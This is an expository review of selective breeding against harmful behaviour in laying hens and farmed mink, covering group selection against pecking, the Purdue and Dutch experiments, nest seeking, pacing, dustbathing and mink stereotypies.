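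Suppose the breeder instead houses sisters together and compares whole cages. A bully's sisters tend to be bullies too, so the harm she does lowers her own family's average. Four mild sisters average 250 eggs and four bullies average 225, so the breeder keeps the mild family without having to find out which hens cause harm.

Real sisters share only some of their genes. When a breeder selects the best individuals, the direction in which the flock's average moves depends on the sign of

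rV_T + (1 − r)[V_D + (n − 1)C]

Here r is the relatedness of cagemates, V_T is the variance of total breeding values, V_D is the genetic variance of direct effects, and C is the covariance between a hen's direct and social genetic effects. C is negative if the hens that do best themselves tend to harm others. If half the flock are bullies, V_D is 100, C is −75 and V_T is about 156. The expression comes to −125 for unrelated cagemates (r = 0), about −55 for half-sisters (r = 0.25) and about +16 for full sisters (r = 0.5). In this flock, choosing the best individuals reduces egg production unless the cagemates are closely related. Choosing the best cages is never expected to reduce egg production, though it works slowly if the cagemates are unrelated.

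Ellen and colleagues predict the same pattern for survival in crossbred hens that show cannibalism, assuming that the breeder selects equally strongly in each case.

| Change in survival per generation | Unrelated cagemates | Half-sisters | Full sisters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best individuals | −8.1 days | 0.0 days | +8.1 days |
| Choosing the best cages | +10.5 days | +17.5 days | +24.1 days |

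In purebred hens, the correlation between direct and social effects was weak, and breeding from the best individuals should add 9.7 days of survival even when cagemates are unrelated, so individual selection doesn't always backfire. In farmed mink, animals that bite more also get bitten more, and breeding from those with the fewest bite marks should reduce biting.

Breeders were already using family averages before Griffing, but for a different reason. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* explains that when heritability is low, averaging over relatives reduces the influence of chance. Sisters did not need to share a cage for this to work.

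Some of the best experimental evidence for the model comes from Japanese quail. *Breeding amiable animals* describes an experiment in which group-housed quail were selected individually for body weight. After 25 generations the birds were no heavier, and mortality by six weeks of age had risen from 6% to 24% because of fighting and cannibalism. *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail* describes an experiment that used the same method to estimate breeding values for birds in family groups and in random groups. Weight rose by 1.30 g per round of selection in the family groups and by 0.13 g in the random groups. The gain in the random groups had a standard error of 0.40 g, so it could easily be zero.

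### The Purdue experiments

In *Selection for Reduction of Beak-Inflicted Injuries Among Caged Hens*, Craig and Muir (1993) selected families on the number of days their hens went without beak-inflicted injuries. They started from a population known for injuring one another, left the beaks intact and kept six pullets to a cage. Each cock's daughters formed a family group of 30 or 36. The test lasted 168 days, from 16 to 40 weeks of age.

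After two generations, selected hens averaged 164.8 days without injury, compared with 155.3 for unselected hens. The maximum was 168 days, so the gain of 9.5 days was 75% of what was possible. The comparison included three selected and three unselected strains, so the difference is less likely to be due to chance than if there had been one of each.

The realised heritability was 0.65, with a standard error of 0.13. This isn't comparable with the figure of about 0.2 for feather pecking in the Danish lines, because it is the heritability of family averages, and much of the chance variation between individual hens cancels out in an average of 30 birds. Craig and Muir's estimates from the founders, also for family averages, were 0.05 to 0.17, and none was statistically significant.

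About 30% of the injuries were around the vent, and selection did not appear to change how injuries were distributed over the body. Selection therefore seems to have reduced injuries in general rather than one particular kind of attack.

A longer experiment began in 1982 with another population of White Leghorns. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, housed each cock's daughters together in a cage, left their beaks intact, and kept or rejected each family as a whole based on its survival and egg production. The cages held nine hens at first and later 12.

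| Measure over a year | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average survival | 169 days | 348 days |
| Eggs per hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Mortality in generation 2 has also been given as 30.6%, but that can't be the annual rate if average survival was 169 days. The 69.4% of hens that lived through the year would alone bring the average to 0.694 × 365 ≈ 253 days. At 68% mortality, the survivors contribute 117 days, and the hens that died need only have lived about 77 days on average.

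Longer survival accounts for most of the extra eggs. If hens had kept laying 0.52 eggs a day but lived for 348 days, each hen housed would have produced about 181 eggs. The rest of the rise to 237 came from a higher rate of laying, which continued to improve by 4% per generation.

Mortality in generation 6 was about the same as among unselected hens living alone (9.1%), which suggests that cagemates were causing few deaths. Muir concluded that group selection might have eliminated the need for beak trimming. Most of the improvement in survival had come by the third generation, which he called the most surprising finding. Selection can work unusually fast on social effects, because each hen's behaviour affects the records of eight others. Better conditions after generation 2 could also have contributed. The control hens lived alone, with no cagemates to peck them, so comparison with them can't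 rule this out.

The comparison in generation 7 avoids this problem because the researchers put selected, control and commercial hens in the same kind of 12-bird cage at the same time. Muir and Craig reported mortality of 20% in the selected line, 54% in the control line and 89% in the commercial strain. Selection had cut deaths by nearly two thirds relative to the control line. The effect is large, but smaller than the fall from 68% to 8.8% suggests. The selected line's mortality was more than twice what it had been a generation earlier, perhaps because of the larger cages.

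The commercial strain had different ancestors, so its 89% mortality does not show that choosing the best individual layers makes hens more violent. ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, a popular account, describes a second Purdue line bred from the most productive hen in each cage, but Muir mentions only the selected families and an unselected control. The evidence that individual selection can backfire comes from Griffing's model and quail.

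### Did the hens peck less?

Selection on survival can work without changing pecking, because hens that are better at avoiding attack or harder to wound also live longer, and so do their sisters.

In a companion paper, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Craig and Muir (1996) compared the behaviour of the three stocks, observing 48 cages of 12 hens from each stock and as many sets of four single cages. In the 12-bird cages, selected hens threatened and attacked one another less than control hens did, and commercial hens did so most. In staged contests between two birds, however, selected and control hens did not differ, and selected males were more aggressive than control males and usually dominated them. Selection had apparently reduced aggression among hens that lived together without making the line less aggressive in general.

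The hens' fearfulness changed little under selection. Selected and control hens usually responded alike in tests of fear and in a frustrating situation, and the researchers found no difference in their everyday activities. *Selection and beak-trimming effects on behavior, cannibalism, and short-term production traits* also found no difference in fearfulness between selected and control pullets early in the laying period.

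The evidence on feather pecking is indirect. Ellen and colleagues report that selected hens in generation 7 had significantly better plumage than control or commercial hens. Fear and general activity were nearly unchanged in the selected line, so the simplest explanation is that harmful pecking decreased. But some of the improvement could have come from hens being better at avoiding pecks. Researchers could separate these explanations by mixing selected and control hens in the same cages and recording which hens pecked and which were injured.

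### The Dutch low-mortality line

Housing every potential parent in a group makes it hard to record how many eggs each one lays. Dutch researchers therefore kept them in individual cages and selected them by how long their relatives, which had intact beaks, survived in family groups of four or five. They did this for six generations within the normal operations of a breeding company.

Ellen and colleagues report how average survival differed between a line selected for high survival, a control line and a line selected for low survival.

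| Generation | High line minus control | Control minus low line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 days | 16 days |
| 5 | −12 days | 40 days |
| 6 | 19 days | 7 days |

The high line outlived the low line by 26 to 29 days each time. It outlived the control line by only about 7 days on average, and in generation 5 it did worse than the control. There was no control line in generations 2 to 4, so the later figures are not a reliable estimate of progress over six generations.

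Selection was weak because the company had to mate its birds before it knew how long most of their relatives would live. Survival also depended heavily on conditions. It differed by 20% between two locations for birds of the same generation, and by 18% between batches kept in the same place but hatched in different weeks. These differences make a genetic gain of a few days per generation easy to miss.

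Behaviour had already changed by the second generation. Hens of the low-mortality line (the high-survival line in the table) struggled and called more when held down, which researchers interpreted as less fear or a different way of coping. They also had more serotonin in their whole blood than hens of the founder line. However, *Long term selection for reduced or increased pecking behaviour in laying hens* reports lower serotonin in the blood plasma of lines selected against pecking, including group-selected lines. The results may differ because platelets hold much of the serotonin in whole blood, but they do not show a simple relationship between serotonin and pecking.

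### Chicks reared by a hen

Farm chicks hatch in incubators and grow up without a mother. Breeders have had no reason to select for chicks that respond to a hen's care, just as they had no reason to select for hens that sit on eggs. If chicks had lost that response, a foster mother would make no difference to them.

Rodenburg, Uitdehaag and colleagues (2009) tested this in *The effects of selection on low mortality and brooding by a mother*, using chicks from the second generation of the low-mortality line and from a control line. They formed 20 groups of 13 female chicks from each line. Half the groups had a heating lamp and half had a foster hen. All lived in floor pens with wood shavings, sand and a low perch.

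The foster hens were Silkies and Wyandottes. The researchers made them broody with 16 hours of light a day and nests that each held three infertile eggs, then replaced the eggs with chicks. Although all 20 chosen hens had been sitting, six ignored their chicks or behaved only negatively towards them. The researchers excluded those six groups, which left 14 with a mother.

At five or six weeks of age, each chick spent five minutes alone in an unfamiliar arena. Chicks with a foster mother stood up and walked sooner than chicks reared under a lamp, and walked more. Chicks from the low-mortality line also walked more than control chicks and gave more distress calls. Rodenburg and colleagues interpret the walking as a sign of less fear or more motivation to explore, and the calls as a sign of a stronger desire for company.

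At 42 weeks, 20% of low-mortality hens had toe wounds, compared with 35% of control hens. The low-mortality hens' combs were also slightly less damaged (3.2 compared with 3.0, where 4 means undamaged), which suggests less aggressive pecking. Plumage did not differ between the lines, perhaps because the litter had prevented most of the severe feather pecking in both.

Being raised by a foster mother made no detectable difference to plumage or wounds. The experiment could have missed a moderate effect because it had only 14 mothered groups. Rodenburg and colleagues also cite a 2007 study by Riber and colleagues in which mortality was 15% lower in groups with a mother. Chicks from laying strains therefore still respond to a hen's care, but it is less certain whether that care makes them less likely to injure one another as adults.

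*Maternal care and selection for low mortality* (2009) reports that rearing by a hen and selection each affected serotonin activity and the release of stress hormone during restraint. Poultry World's *Preventing feather pecking in laying hens* goes further, stating that both help birds peck at their surroundings instead of each other. That is plausible, but walking in an arena and wounds at 42 weeks do not measure where birds peck.

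Rodenburg and colleagues also conclude that fearfulness plays a key role in pecking and cannibalism, but the other selection experiments make this doubtful. Purdue's selected hens were about as fearful as their controls, yet far fewer died. In the Danish and German lines, the hens selected to peck less were generally the less active ones in fear tests. Selection can evidently reduce harmful pecking whether or not it makes hens bolder.

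### Changing the hen or changing the cage

Craig and Swanson had proposed genetic selection to reduce welfare problems, and the Purdue results gave that proposal its strongest support. Muir judged that group selection had improved the hens' well-being. He and Craig also inferred that better housing may be unnecessary if breeders can adapt hens to cages.

The obvious objection is that this changes the animal to suit the system. D'Eath, Conington and colleagues, in *Breeding for behavioural change in farm animals*, note that breeders rarely select on behaviour, although this could improve welfare and production, and they treat doing so as both an ethical and a practical question. *Staying good while playing God* observes that until the twentieth century people could not really use breeding to change animals at will. Now that breeders have that power, they are more clearly responsible for the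 animals they produce. They are also more clearly responsible for the housing those animals make possible, because a farmer has less reason to replace crowded cages if fewer hens die in them.

Low mortality shows that hens aren't killing one another, but it doesn't show that they have what they want. In the 12-bird cages, Purdue's selected hens spent their day much as control hens did, and hens of every stock were more fearful there than in single cages. If the cage frustrated the control hens by depriving them of litter or a nest, it probably frustrated the selected hens too.

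The best reply is that fewer injuries benefit hens in any kind of housing. The Dutch results support this, since the researchers selected for survival in cages but found fewer wounds in floor pens with litter. It also seems to matter which behaviour breeders remove. Hens benefit when their cagemates don't attack them, whatever else their housing lacks. Breeding out the desire for a nest is more troubling because its main purpose is to excuse not providing one.

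This is a good argument for selecting against harmful pecking, but not for keeping the cages. Relying on selection alone is also risky. If frustration makes hens peck, selection could remove the pecking but leave the frustration, and the farmer would lose a visible sign that something was wrong. None of these experiments measured how hard the selected hens would work for litter, so the hens may still be frustrated.

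In their 2026 assessment of turkey farming, Nielsen and colleagues recommend combining genetic selection with better housing and management. They note that beak trimming limits the damage a bird can do but does not prevent injurious pecking. They want farms to phase out trimming, but only once other measures against pecking are in place, including selection, more space, suitable light and materials to peck at.

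### Breeding against pecking on commercial farms

Breeding companies already had much of what family selection requires, because they commonly evaluate a cock by housing his daughters together and recording their eggs and deaths. Ellen and colleagues explain that these records reflect the harm sisters do to one another, even if the company never estimates social effects.

Some companies now also score plumage. *Comparison of linear mixed models for genetic feather score analysis* (Osorio-Gallardo and Bijma, 2025) used records from 111,761 crossbred hens, the daughters of 2,104 cocks. The breeding company Hendrix Genetics tested the hens on 20 farms between 2014 and 2021. Staff scored feathers as 10 (perfect), 15 (damaged) or 20 (bald patches), and recorded how many hens in each cage had each score, but not which hens. A simple model based on cage averages predicted as accurately as more complicated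 ones, so breeders can select against pecking without identifying the hens that peck.

The hens' average feather damage score rose from 11.3 at 45 weeks of age to 14.0 at 70 weeks for the back, and from 12.4 to 14.8 for the neck. Because 94% of the hens survived to 70 weeks, selecting on deaths alone would ignore much of this damage.

Lohmann Breeders' *Selection on beak shape to reduce feather pecking in laying hens* describes a different approach, selecting individual hens with blunt beaks. The company has measured beak shape for this purpose, and it also selects families for intact plumage and survival. In group cages, hens with shorter, blunter beaks tended to have better feathers, but the genetic correlations ranged from −0.30 to +0.05 across lines. If selecting for blunt beaks works, it may do so by making each peck less harmful, without changing the hen's motivation to peck.

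Selection in small cages may also be a poor guide to behaviour in a barn with thousands of birds. Ellen and colleagues knew of no experiment that had selected on social effects in large groups, where it is hard to tell which hens interact. They suggested tracking each bird's position with sensors, and researchers have since explored using sensors to record feather pecking itself. WATTAgNet's *Genomic selection programs prepare today's layers for varied environments* reports that companies test each cock's daughters on several farms and in different types of housing, because some families perform very differently in different environments. According to Hendrix Genetics' *Selecting for improved animal welfare contributes to more sustainable production of eggs*, the genetics of hen behaviour in cage-free housing is still poorly understood.

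Crossbreeding makes selection harder because farms keep crossbred hens, while the Purdue and Dutch experiments selected purebred lines. The genetic correlation between two commercial crosses was almost 1 for direct effects on survival but 0.41 for social effects. A family that is harmless in one cross may be more harmful in another, so companies need to test crossbred daughters.

Injurious pecking was still a major problem for the egg industry in October 2026, according to *Early behavioral predictors of injurious pecking*. It cites a study of French flocks in which a third of the hens had damaged plumage despite beak trimming, which several European countries have banned or are phasing out. The paper also reports an attempt to identify future peckers in two commercial strains from their behaviour in tests before and around the start of laying. The model misclassified 26% of the high peckers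 and 35% of the low peckers among the brown hens, and 30% and 48% among the white hens. Guessing would get about half wrong.

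## Nest seeking, dustbathing and repetitive pacing under selection

Breeders had commercial reasons to select against broodiness and harmful pecking, but little reason to select against nest seeking or dustbathing, which cost them very little. Researchers have also mostly chosen problem behaviours for their selection experiments. In the experiments covered by *Genetic selection for poultry behaviour*, they selected quail or chickens for fearfulness, sociability, feather pecking, stress hormone release and growth.

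This weakens the argument that nest seeking and dustbathing are too deeply rooted to breed out. To show that a behaviour resists selection, researchers would have to keep records good enough to tell the birds apart, select against the behaviour for several generations, and find that it hardly changed.

The survival of dustbathing in cages where it is useless is also a weak test of whether selective breeding can eliminate it. If hens with a strong urge to dustbathe leave as many offspring as hens with a weak one, the average urge should stay roughly the same. Only chance and the slow build-up of new mutations would change it, and a few dozen generations in cages is a short time for mutations to have much effect.

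### Why a hen that never sits still looks for a nest

Nest seeking comes before laying, and incubation comes after a clutch has built up. In *Genetic analysis of strain differences in pre-laying behaviour in the fowl*, Mills (1983) traces nest seeking to progesterone and oestrogen, which the empty follicle releases when its yolk leaves the ovary. About 24 hours later, the hen starts to look for a nest. The egg is usually ready to lay by then, but she searches even if it isn't.

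Before laying, a hen becomes restless and moves away from the flock, sometimes giving a particular call. She then walks between possible nest sites with a high-stepping gait, and often settles where she has laid before. She crouches and turns while pushing her feet backwards, which scrapes a hollow in loose litter. She also drops pieces of litter on her back, and they slide off onto the rim of the nest.

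The nest-seeking sequence begins with ovulation and doesn't depend on the rise in prolactin that keeps a broody hen on her eggs. Breeding could therefore remove broodiness without affecting nest seeking. Selection for egg production gives hens more occasions to seek a nest, because a hen that lays 300 eggs a year ovulates at least 300 times.

White Leghorns have almost lost incubation, but they still spend longer in the nest to lay an egg than Rhode Island hens do. Bécot, Bédère and Le Roy, in *Selection of hens on laying eggs in a cage-free system*, report averages of 45 minutes for Leghorns and 30 minutes for Rhode Island hens.

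Conventional cages have no nests. *Dichotomy in choice of nest characteristics by caged laying hens* cites studies in which hens were highly motivated to reach a suitable site before laying, and often paced more and sat less if they couldn't. Mills describes this repetitive pacing as a sign of frustration. Pacing also uses energy, and the hen may scrape herself on the sides of the cage.

### Pacers and sitters

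In 1969 David Wood-Gush and A. B. Gilbert described how hens of two strains behaved in cages before laying. Hens of the S strain, which came from White Leghorns, typically paced, while those of the T strain, which came from a cross between Rhode Island Reds and Light Sussex, typically sat.

Mills studied descendants of these strains and selected each for its existing behaviour, breeding from the S hens that paced most and the T hens that sat most. He chose four to six hens each time. He had no behavioural records for cocks, so he used brothers of the original hens or of other selected hens. The figures are averages for the ten minutes before laying.

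| Measure | Founders | Generation 1 | Generation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S line, paces per minute | 27.8 | 30.0 | 50.9 |
| S line, share of time sitting | 18% | 7% | 7% |
| T line, paces per minute | 6.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| T line, share of time sitting | 55% | 63% | 71% |
| Hens observed (S line / T line) | 22 / 28 | 10 / 21 | 20 / 16 |

By the second generation, no S hen sat for long and no T hen paced repetitively, though both exceptions had occurred among the founders.

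Only the rise in the S line's pacing was statistically significant, and there was no unselected line for comparison. Mills argued that changes in conditions could not easily explain the results, because he reared the lines together and their pacing changed in opposite directions. That is reasonable, but with so few parents, chance genetic changes could also have contributed. The experiment is fairly good evidence that pacing before laying is heritable, but much weaker evidence that breeders can remove it, since Mills selected for pacing in the strain that paced, and the T hens paced little to begin with.

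The crosses between the strains are more encouraging for a breeder, because one cross with a sitting strain was apparently enough to remove most of the pacing. Mills observed 21 F1 hens in a first trial and 37 in a second. Their sitting time was between those of the two parent strains, but they paced about as little as T hens. It made no difference which strain the father came from, so neither behaviour depends mainly on the Z chromosome.

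Mills also crossed F1 birds back to the S line, and some but not all of the 20 daughters paced. This would happen if a single recessive gene caused pacing, because about half of the daughters would have two copies. It would also happen if many genes contributed and a hen paced only when her liability was above a threshold.

### Lower standards for a nest

Mills thought that a T hen that sits quietly in a cage is more likely to have accepted the cage floor as a nest than to lack the urge to find one. In his account, T hens respond to cage features that only poorly resemble a nest, while S hens do not, so S hens keep searching and become frustrated. Earlier experiments by Wood-Gush, who changed the slope of the cage floor or replaced the wire with a solid floor and litter, also suggested that the strains differ in what makes them sit.

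Mills tested some alternative explanations. The strains did not seem to differ in how they responded to unpleasant stimuli or to being prevented from feeding, and T hens were not generally more willing to accept a poor substitute for a familiar stimulus. The difference therefore seems specific to nesting, although tests on strains this small could have missed modest differences in temperament.

If Mills is right, the T hen has a lower threshold than the S hen, at least for sitting, which is the opposite of the change Price described. She is still moved to nest, but is satisfied with less. This would improve her welfare in a cage without requiring breeders to remove the motivation. Making the floor worse, for example steeper, could test this. A hen with low standards should start to pace when she can't find an acceptable place, whereas a hen with no urge to nest should not.

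Selecting directly against restlessness may be slow. Bécot and colleagues describe a 1990 study in which Heil and colleagues filmed hens in individual cages before laying. The heritability was 0.06 for the duration of agitation, 0.04 for attempts to escape and 0.33 for whether the hen sat or stood to lay. If a breeder chose parents one standard deviation calmer than average in each generation, the flock would take about 17 generations to become one standard deviation calmer (1 ÷ 0.06). The same change in posture would take about three generations.

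These figures don't fit easily with the rapid rise in pacing in Mills's S line. Heil and colleagues studied Leghorns from a different population and measured how long the agitation lasted rather than how fast a hen paced, so both results could be right. Posture looks like the better trait to select on, if hens that sit to lay are also less frustrated.

Mills thought recording would be practical, because an observer could sort about 80% of the hens in a battery house into pacers and non-pacers in a day. But he wanted farmers to first establish what hens need, then design the housing around it as far as they could afford, and select only against the problems that remained. He noted that nobody would need to breed against pacing before laying if farms changed to deep litter. No experiment seems to have selected against nest seeking itself for long enough to find out whether hens would stop.

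### Breeding hens to use nests

Breeders are now selecting in the opposite direction. Hoeksema, Baes and colleagues (2026), in *Genome-wide association study of durations in zones of an aviary*, report that about 62% of laying hens in the European Union were in cage-free systems in 2024. In these systems, farmers have to collect by hand any eggs laid outside the nests, and many are dirty or broken. Bécot and colleagues report that breeders now include nesting traits in the selection objectives of pure lines.

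Researchers have developed electronic nests to measure these traits. Each hen carries a transponder, usually on the leg, and an antenna records when she enters and leaves. The egg rolls past a sensor, so the system can match it to the hen that laid it. This matching works only in nests that hold one hen at a time, because in a shared nest any of several hens could have laid the egg.

| Trait | Hens | Heritability | Reported by |
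|---|---|---|---|
| Share of eggs laid outside nests | 14,258 Rhode Island | 0.39 (daily), 0.44 (weekly) | Bécot and colleagues |
| Number of eggs laid in nests | 272 Rhode Island | 0.05 to 0.45, depending on age | Bécot and colleagues |
| Time in the nest to lay an egg | Hens in floor pens | 0.10 to 0.56, depending on age | Bécot and colleagues |
| Time on the nest level of an aviary | 1,098 white hens | 0.16 to 0.41, depending on age | Hoeksema and colleagues |

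The first estimate comes from by far the largest study, by Settar and colleagues in 2006, but it may be too high. They kept hens in pens of 18 sisters or half-sisters. Hens like to lay where others are laying, so a habit that spreads through a pen could look like a genetic trait of the family. The aviary figures measure nest seeking only loosely, because hens can also go to that level to perch or to avoid one another.

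Even so, there is clearly enough genetic variation for breeders to change where hens lay, though it is less clear which underlying trait they would be changing. Bécot and colleagues cite video studies in which some hens consistently laid outside the nests. These hens spent more time searching and exploring in the hour before laying than hens that used the nests, probably because the nests didn't suit them. Selecting against floor eggs may therefore favour hens that are easily satisfied, as Mills thought his T hens were, without necessarily strengthening the motivation to find a nest.

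Appleby (1984) noted that medium-weight laying hybrids lay on the floor more than light ones. Strains also differ in which sites they choose and how they behave before laying, but he found no clear connection between those differences and floor laying. Within strains, body weight did not explain which hens used nests, although heavier hens might have more trouble reaching them.

Selection could also shorten nesting. Bécot and colleagues suggest that if hens spent less time in the nest, others could use it sooner and fewer would lay on the floor. Selecting for short visits might produce hens that choose a nest quickly or hens that leave out part of the nesting behaviour, and nobody seems to have tested which.

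### Dustbathing

Breeders usually keep the breeding stock of laying strains in individual cages for all or part of their lives, where they can count each hen's eggs. Dustbathing has had no obvious use in those cages for many generations, but hens still do it. Jacobs (2021), in *All chickens do it*, summarises research by Tessa Grebey and colleagues on several commercial strains, all of which dustbathed. White hens bathed for 13 to 15 minutes at a time in groups of 10 or 11, and brown hens for 7 to 9 minutes in groups of three or four.

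Those differences may be partly genetic, in which case breeders could select on them. But a hen may also bathe for longer because she is in a larger group.

In 1987, Gerken and Petersen described lines of Japanese quail selected directly for more or for less dustbathing. ISAE (1991), the programme of an applied ethology congress in Edinburgh, lists a later study by Gerken of how this selection affected quails' reactions to unfamiliar substrates. Testing those reactions is useful because a quail that bathes less may have a weaker urge to bathe or may accept fewer materials.

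Low-line birds that never dustbathed, even when given fresh sand after several days without any, would be the best candidates for having lost the behaviour altogether. No comparable selection experiment seems to exist in chickens, so it is unknown whether breeders could produce a hen that doesn't dustbathe, or how many generations it would take.

### Laying strains from 1950 to the 1990s

Selection for eggs could have unintentionally changed other behaviours. *Effects of Genetic Selection on Behavioral Profiles of Single Comb White Leghorn* (Anderson, Jones and colleagues, 2007) looked for such changes by comparing a commercial stock with three older strains. Canadian researchers had founded these strains in 1950, 1959 and 1972 from the laying stocks of the time. The birds had since mated at random, so the strains roughly preserve the genes of older commercial hens. The modern stock dates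 from the 1990s (the paper gives both 1993 and 1999) and shares ancestors with all three strains.

Chicks of all four stocks hatched at the same time and grew up in the same housing, which removes the main problem with comparing old records and new ones. The researchers observed 48 hens of each stock, six to a cage, from 22 to 90 weeks of age. They watched the hens on two consecutive days every four weeks, in the early morning, at midday and in the evening.

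Anderson and colleagues found no significant differences between the stocks in standing, moving, preening, feeding, drinking, feather pecking, aggression or fearfulness. Age and moulting affected behaviour more than half a century of breeding did. They concluded that commercial selection had not changed the behaviour patterns of laying strains.

The conclusion is stronger than the data allow. The 48 hens of each stock lived in only two blocks of four cages, so the estimates were imprecise. Commercial hens crouched about 30% less often than hens of the 1950 strain (0.048 versus 0.069 times a minute) and moved about 30% less (0.013 versus 0.019). These differences may be due to chance, but the experiment couldn't distinguish a 30% change from no change, so it can't rule out moderate effects of selection.

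The researchers also did not record nesting or dustbathing, and the cages had no litter, so the results do not show whether those behaviours have changed. Malmkvist and Hansen (2001), in *The welfare of farmed mink (Mustela vison) in relation to behavioural selection*, cite a 1995 report by Kjaer of altered nesting in laying hens selected in cages, and suggest that such hens may adapt less well to systems where they have to search for a nest.

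The comparison starts in 1950, when Leghorns already had a reputation for not going broody, so it would not show any changes in behaviour before then, which could have been large.

Anderson and colleagues contrast their results with the views of Muir and Craig. But selection for egg production could easily fail to change a behaviour that more direct selection, like that at Purdue, would change.

### Breeding mink that pace less

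Selecting against a stereotypy such as pacing may make animals better off or only make them look better off. Researchers have studied this in farmed mink, which live in wire cages and pace mostly in the hours before feeding.

Mink farmers in Denmark already select against another abnormal behaviour, fur chewing, in which mink suck or gnaw the hair off themselves or their cagemates. Malmkvist and Hansen report a heritability of about 0.3. Danish researchers bred lines for and against chewing a cagemate's neck, and within a few generations the lines also differed in chewing of the body and tail. Selection against fur chewing nearly eradicated it. When researchers compared 12 mink from each line, they found no difference in how the animals otherwise spent their time or in their physical reactions to repeated handling. This suggests the mink bred against chewing had not taken up another abnormal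 behaviour, though 12 animals per line is too few to be sure.

Stereotypies also respond to selection. Hansen, Jeppesen and Berg (2010), in *Stereotypic behaviour in farm mink (Neovison vison) can be reduced by selection*, observed 1,484 adult females and counted any movement that a mink repeated at least five times without an apparent purpose. The heritability was again about 0.3, and selecting for either more or less of this behaviour changed how often mink did it.

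*Selection against stereotypic behaviour may have contradictory consequences* (Svendsen, Hansen and colleagues, 2007) compared 132 mink from a low-stereotypy line with 139 from a high-stereotypy line. The low-line mink performed fewer stereotypies, were less active and weighed more on average. They also had lower concentrations of cortisol breakdown products in their faeces, which the researchers took as a sign of better welfare. The lines did not differ in reproduction.

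The hormone result counts against one early concern. *The relationship between stress, stereotypic behavior and physiological state in farmed mink* had warned against breeding mink that look calm but are under high stress, citing evidence that animals with many stereotypies often have low cortisol, perhaps because the movement helps them cope. If selection had removed a way of coping and left the stress, the low line should have had more cortisol, but it had less.

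This still doesn't show that the low line was more content. Exercise can raise cortisol, so mink that move less may produce less of it for that reason alone. There was also only one line of each kind, and chance genetic changes could have affected activity, hormones or weight. The weight difference is the least likely to be due to chance, because Hansen and colleagues found that genes for more stereotypy tended to go with lower body weight. They did not confirm a genetic link between stereotypies and ordinary activity.

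Svendsen and colleagues found no clear difference in temperament between the lines, but within the high line, mink with more stereotypies tended to be more confident. Earlier work had found more fearful animals among mink with few stereotypies. Selecting only against pacing might therefore favour timid mink that hide, which is why Svendsen and colleagues thought it could have contradictory effects on welfare.

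The evidence is better for selection on fear. Since 1988, Danish researchers have bred one line of mink for approaching people and another for avoiding them. Malmkvist and Hansen report that the confident mink were also less fearful of new objects and had less cortisol in their blood after handling, although their adrenal glands could produce as much as the fearful mink's. A smaller dose of an anti-anxiety drug was enough to make them approach people and objects more. These results suggest that selection changed how frightened the mink were, as well as how they behaved when frightened.

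A running wheel can help show whether a mink without stereotypies has a frustrated urge to move. Malmkvist, Díez-León and Christensen (2024), in *Animals with various forms of abnormal behaviour differ in learning performance*, screened 1,151 females on a research farm and chose 150 with different kinds of abnormal behaviour or none. They gave 88 a wheel for ten days. Mink that paced averaged 1,435 wheel turns a day, compared with 344 for mink with no abnormal behaviour. Pacing fell while the mink had wheels.

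Mink without stereotypies thus seem to have less desire to run, rather than suppressing an equal desire. If the same is true of the selected lines, breeding against pacing would have reduced the motivation as well as the behaviour. But Malmkvist and colleagues chose their mink from an ordinary breeding stock, and those animals may have lacked stereotypies because of their experiences rather than their genes.

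Mink with little interest in running could also lack interest in general. During the hours before feeding, mink with no abnormal behaviour were in their nest boxes at a median of nine of up to ten checks, compared with two for the pacers. They also passed fewer of the three stages in a learning test, an average of 1.4 compared with 2.1. Malmkvist and colleagues ask whether such animals are relaxed, bored, apathetic or frightened. In a separate test, the quiet mink spent 13 seconds sniffing a stick that a person pushed into the cage, about twice as long as mink with abnormal behaviour. This counts against fear and apathy as general explanations, but the quiet mink may still be bored for the rest of the day.
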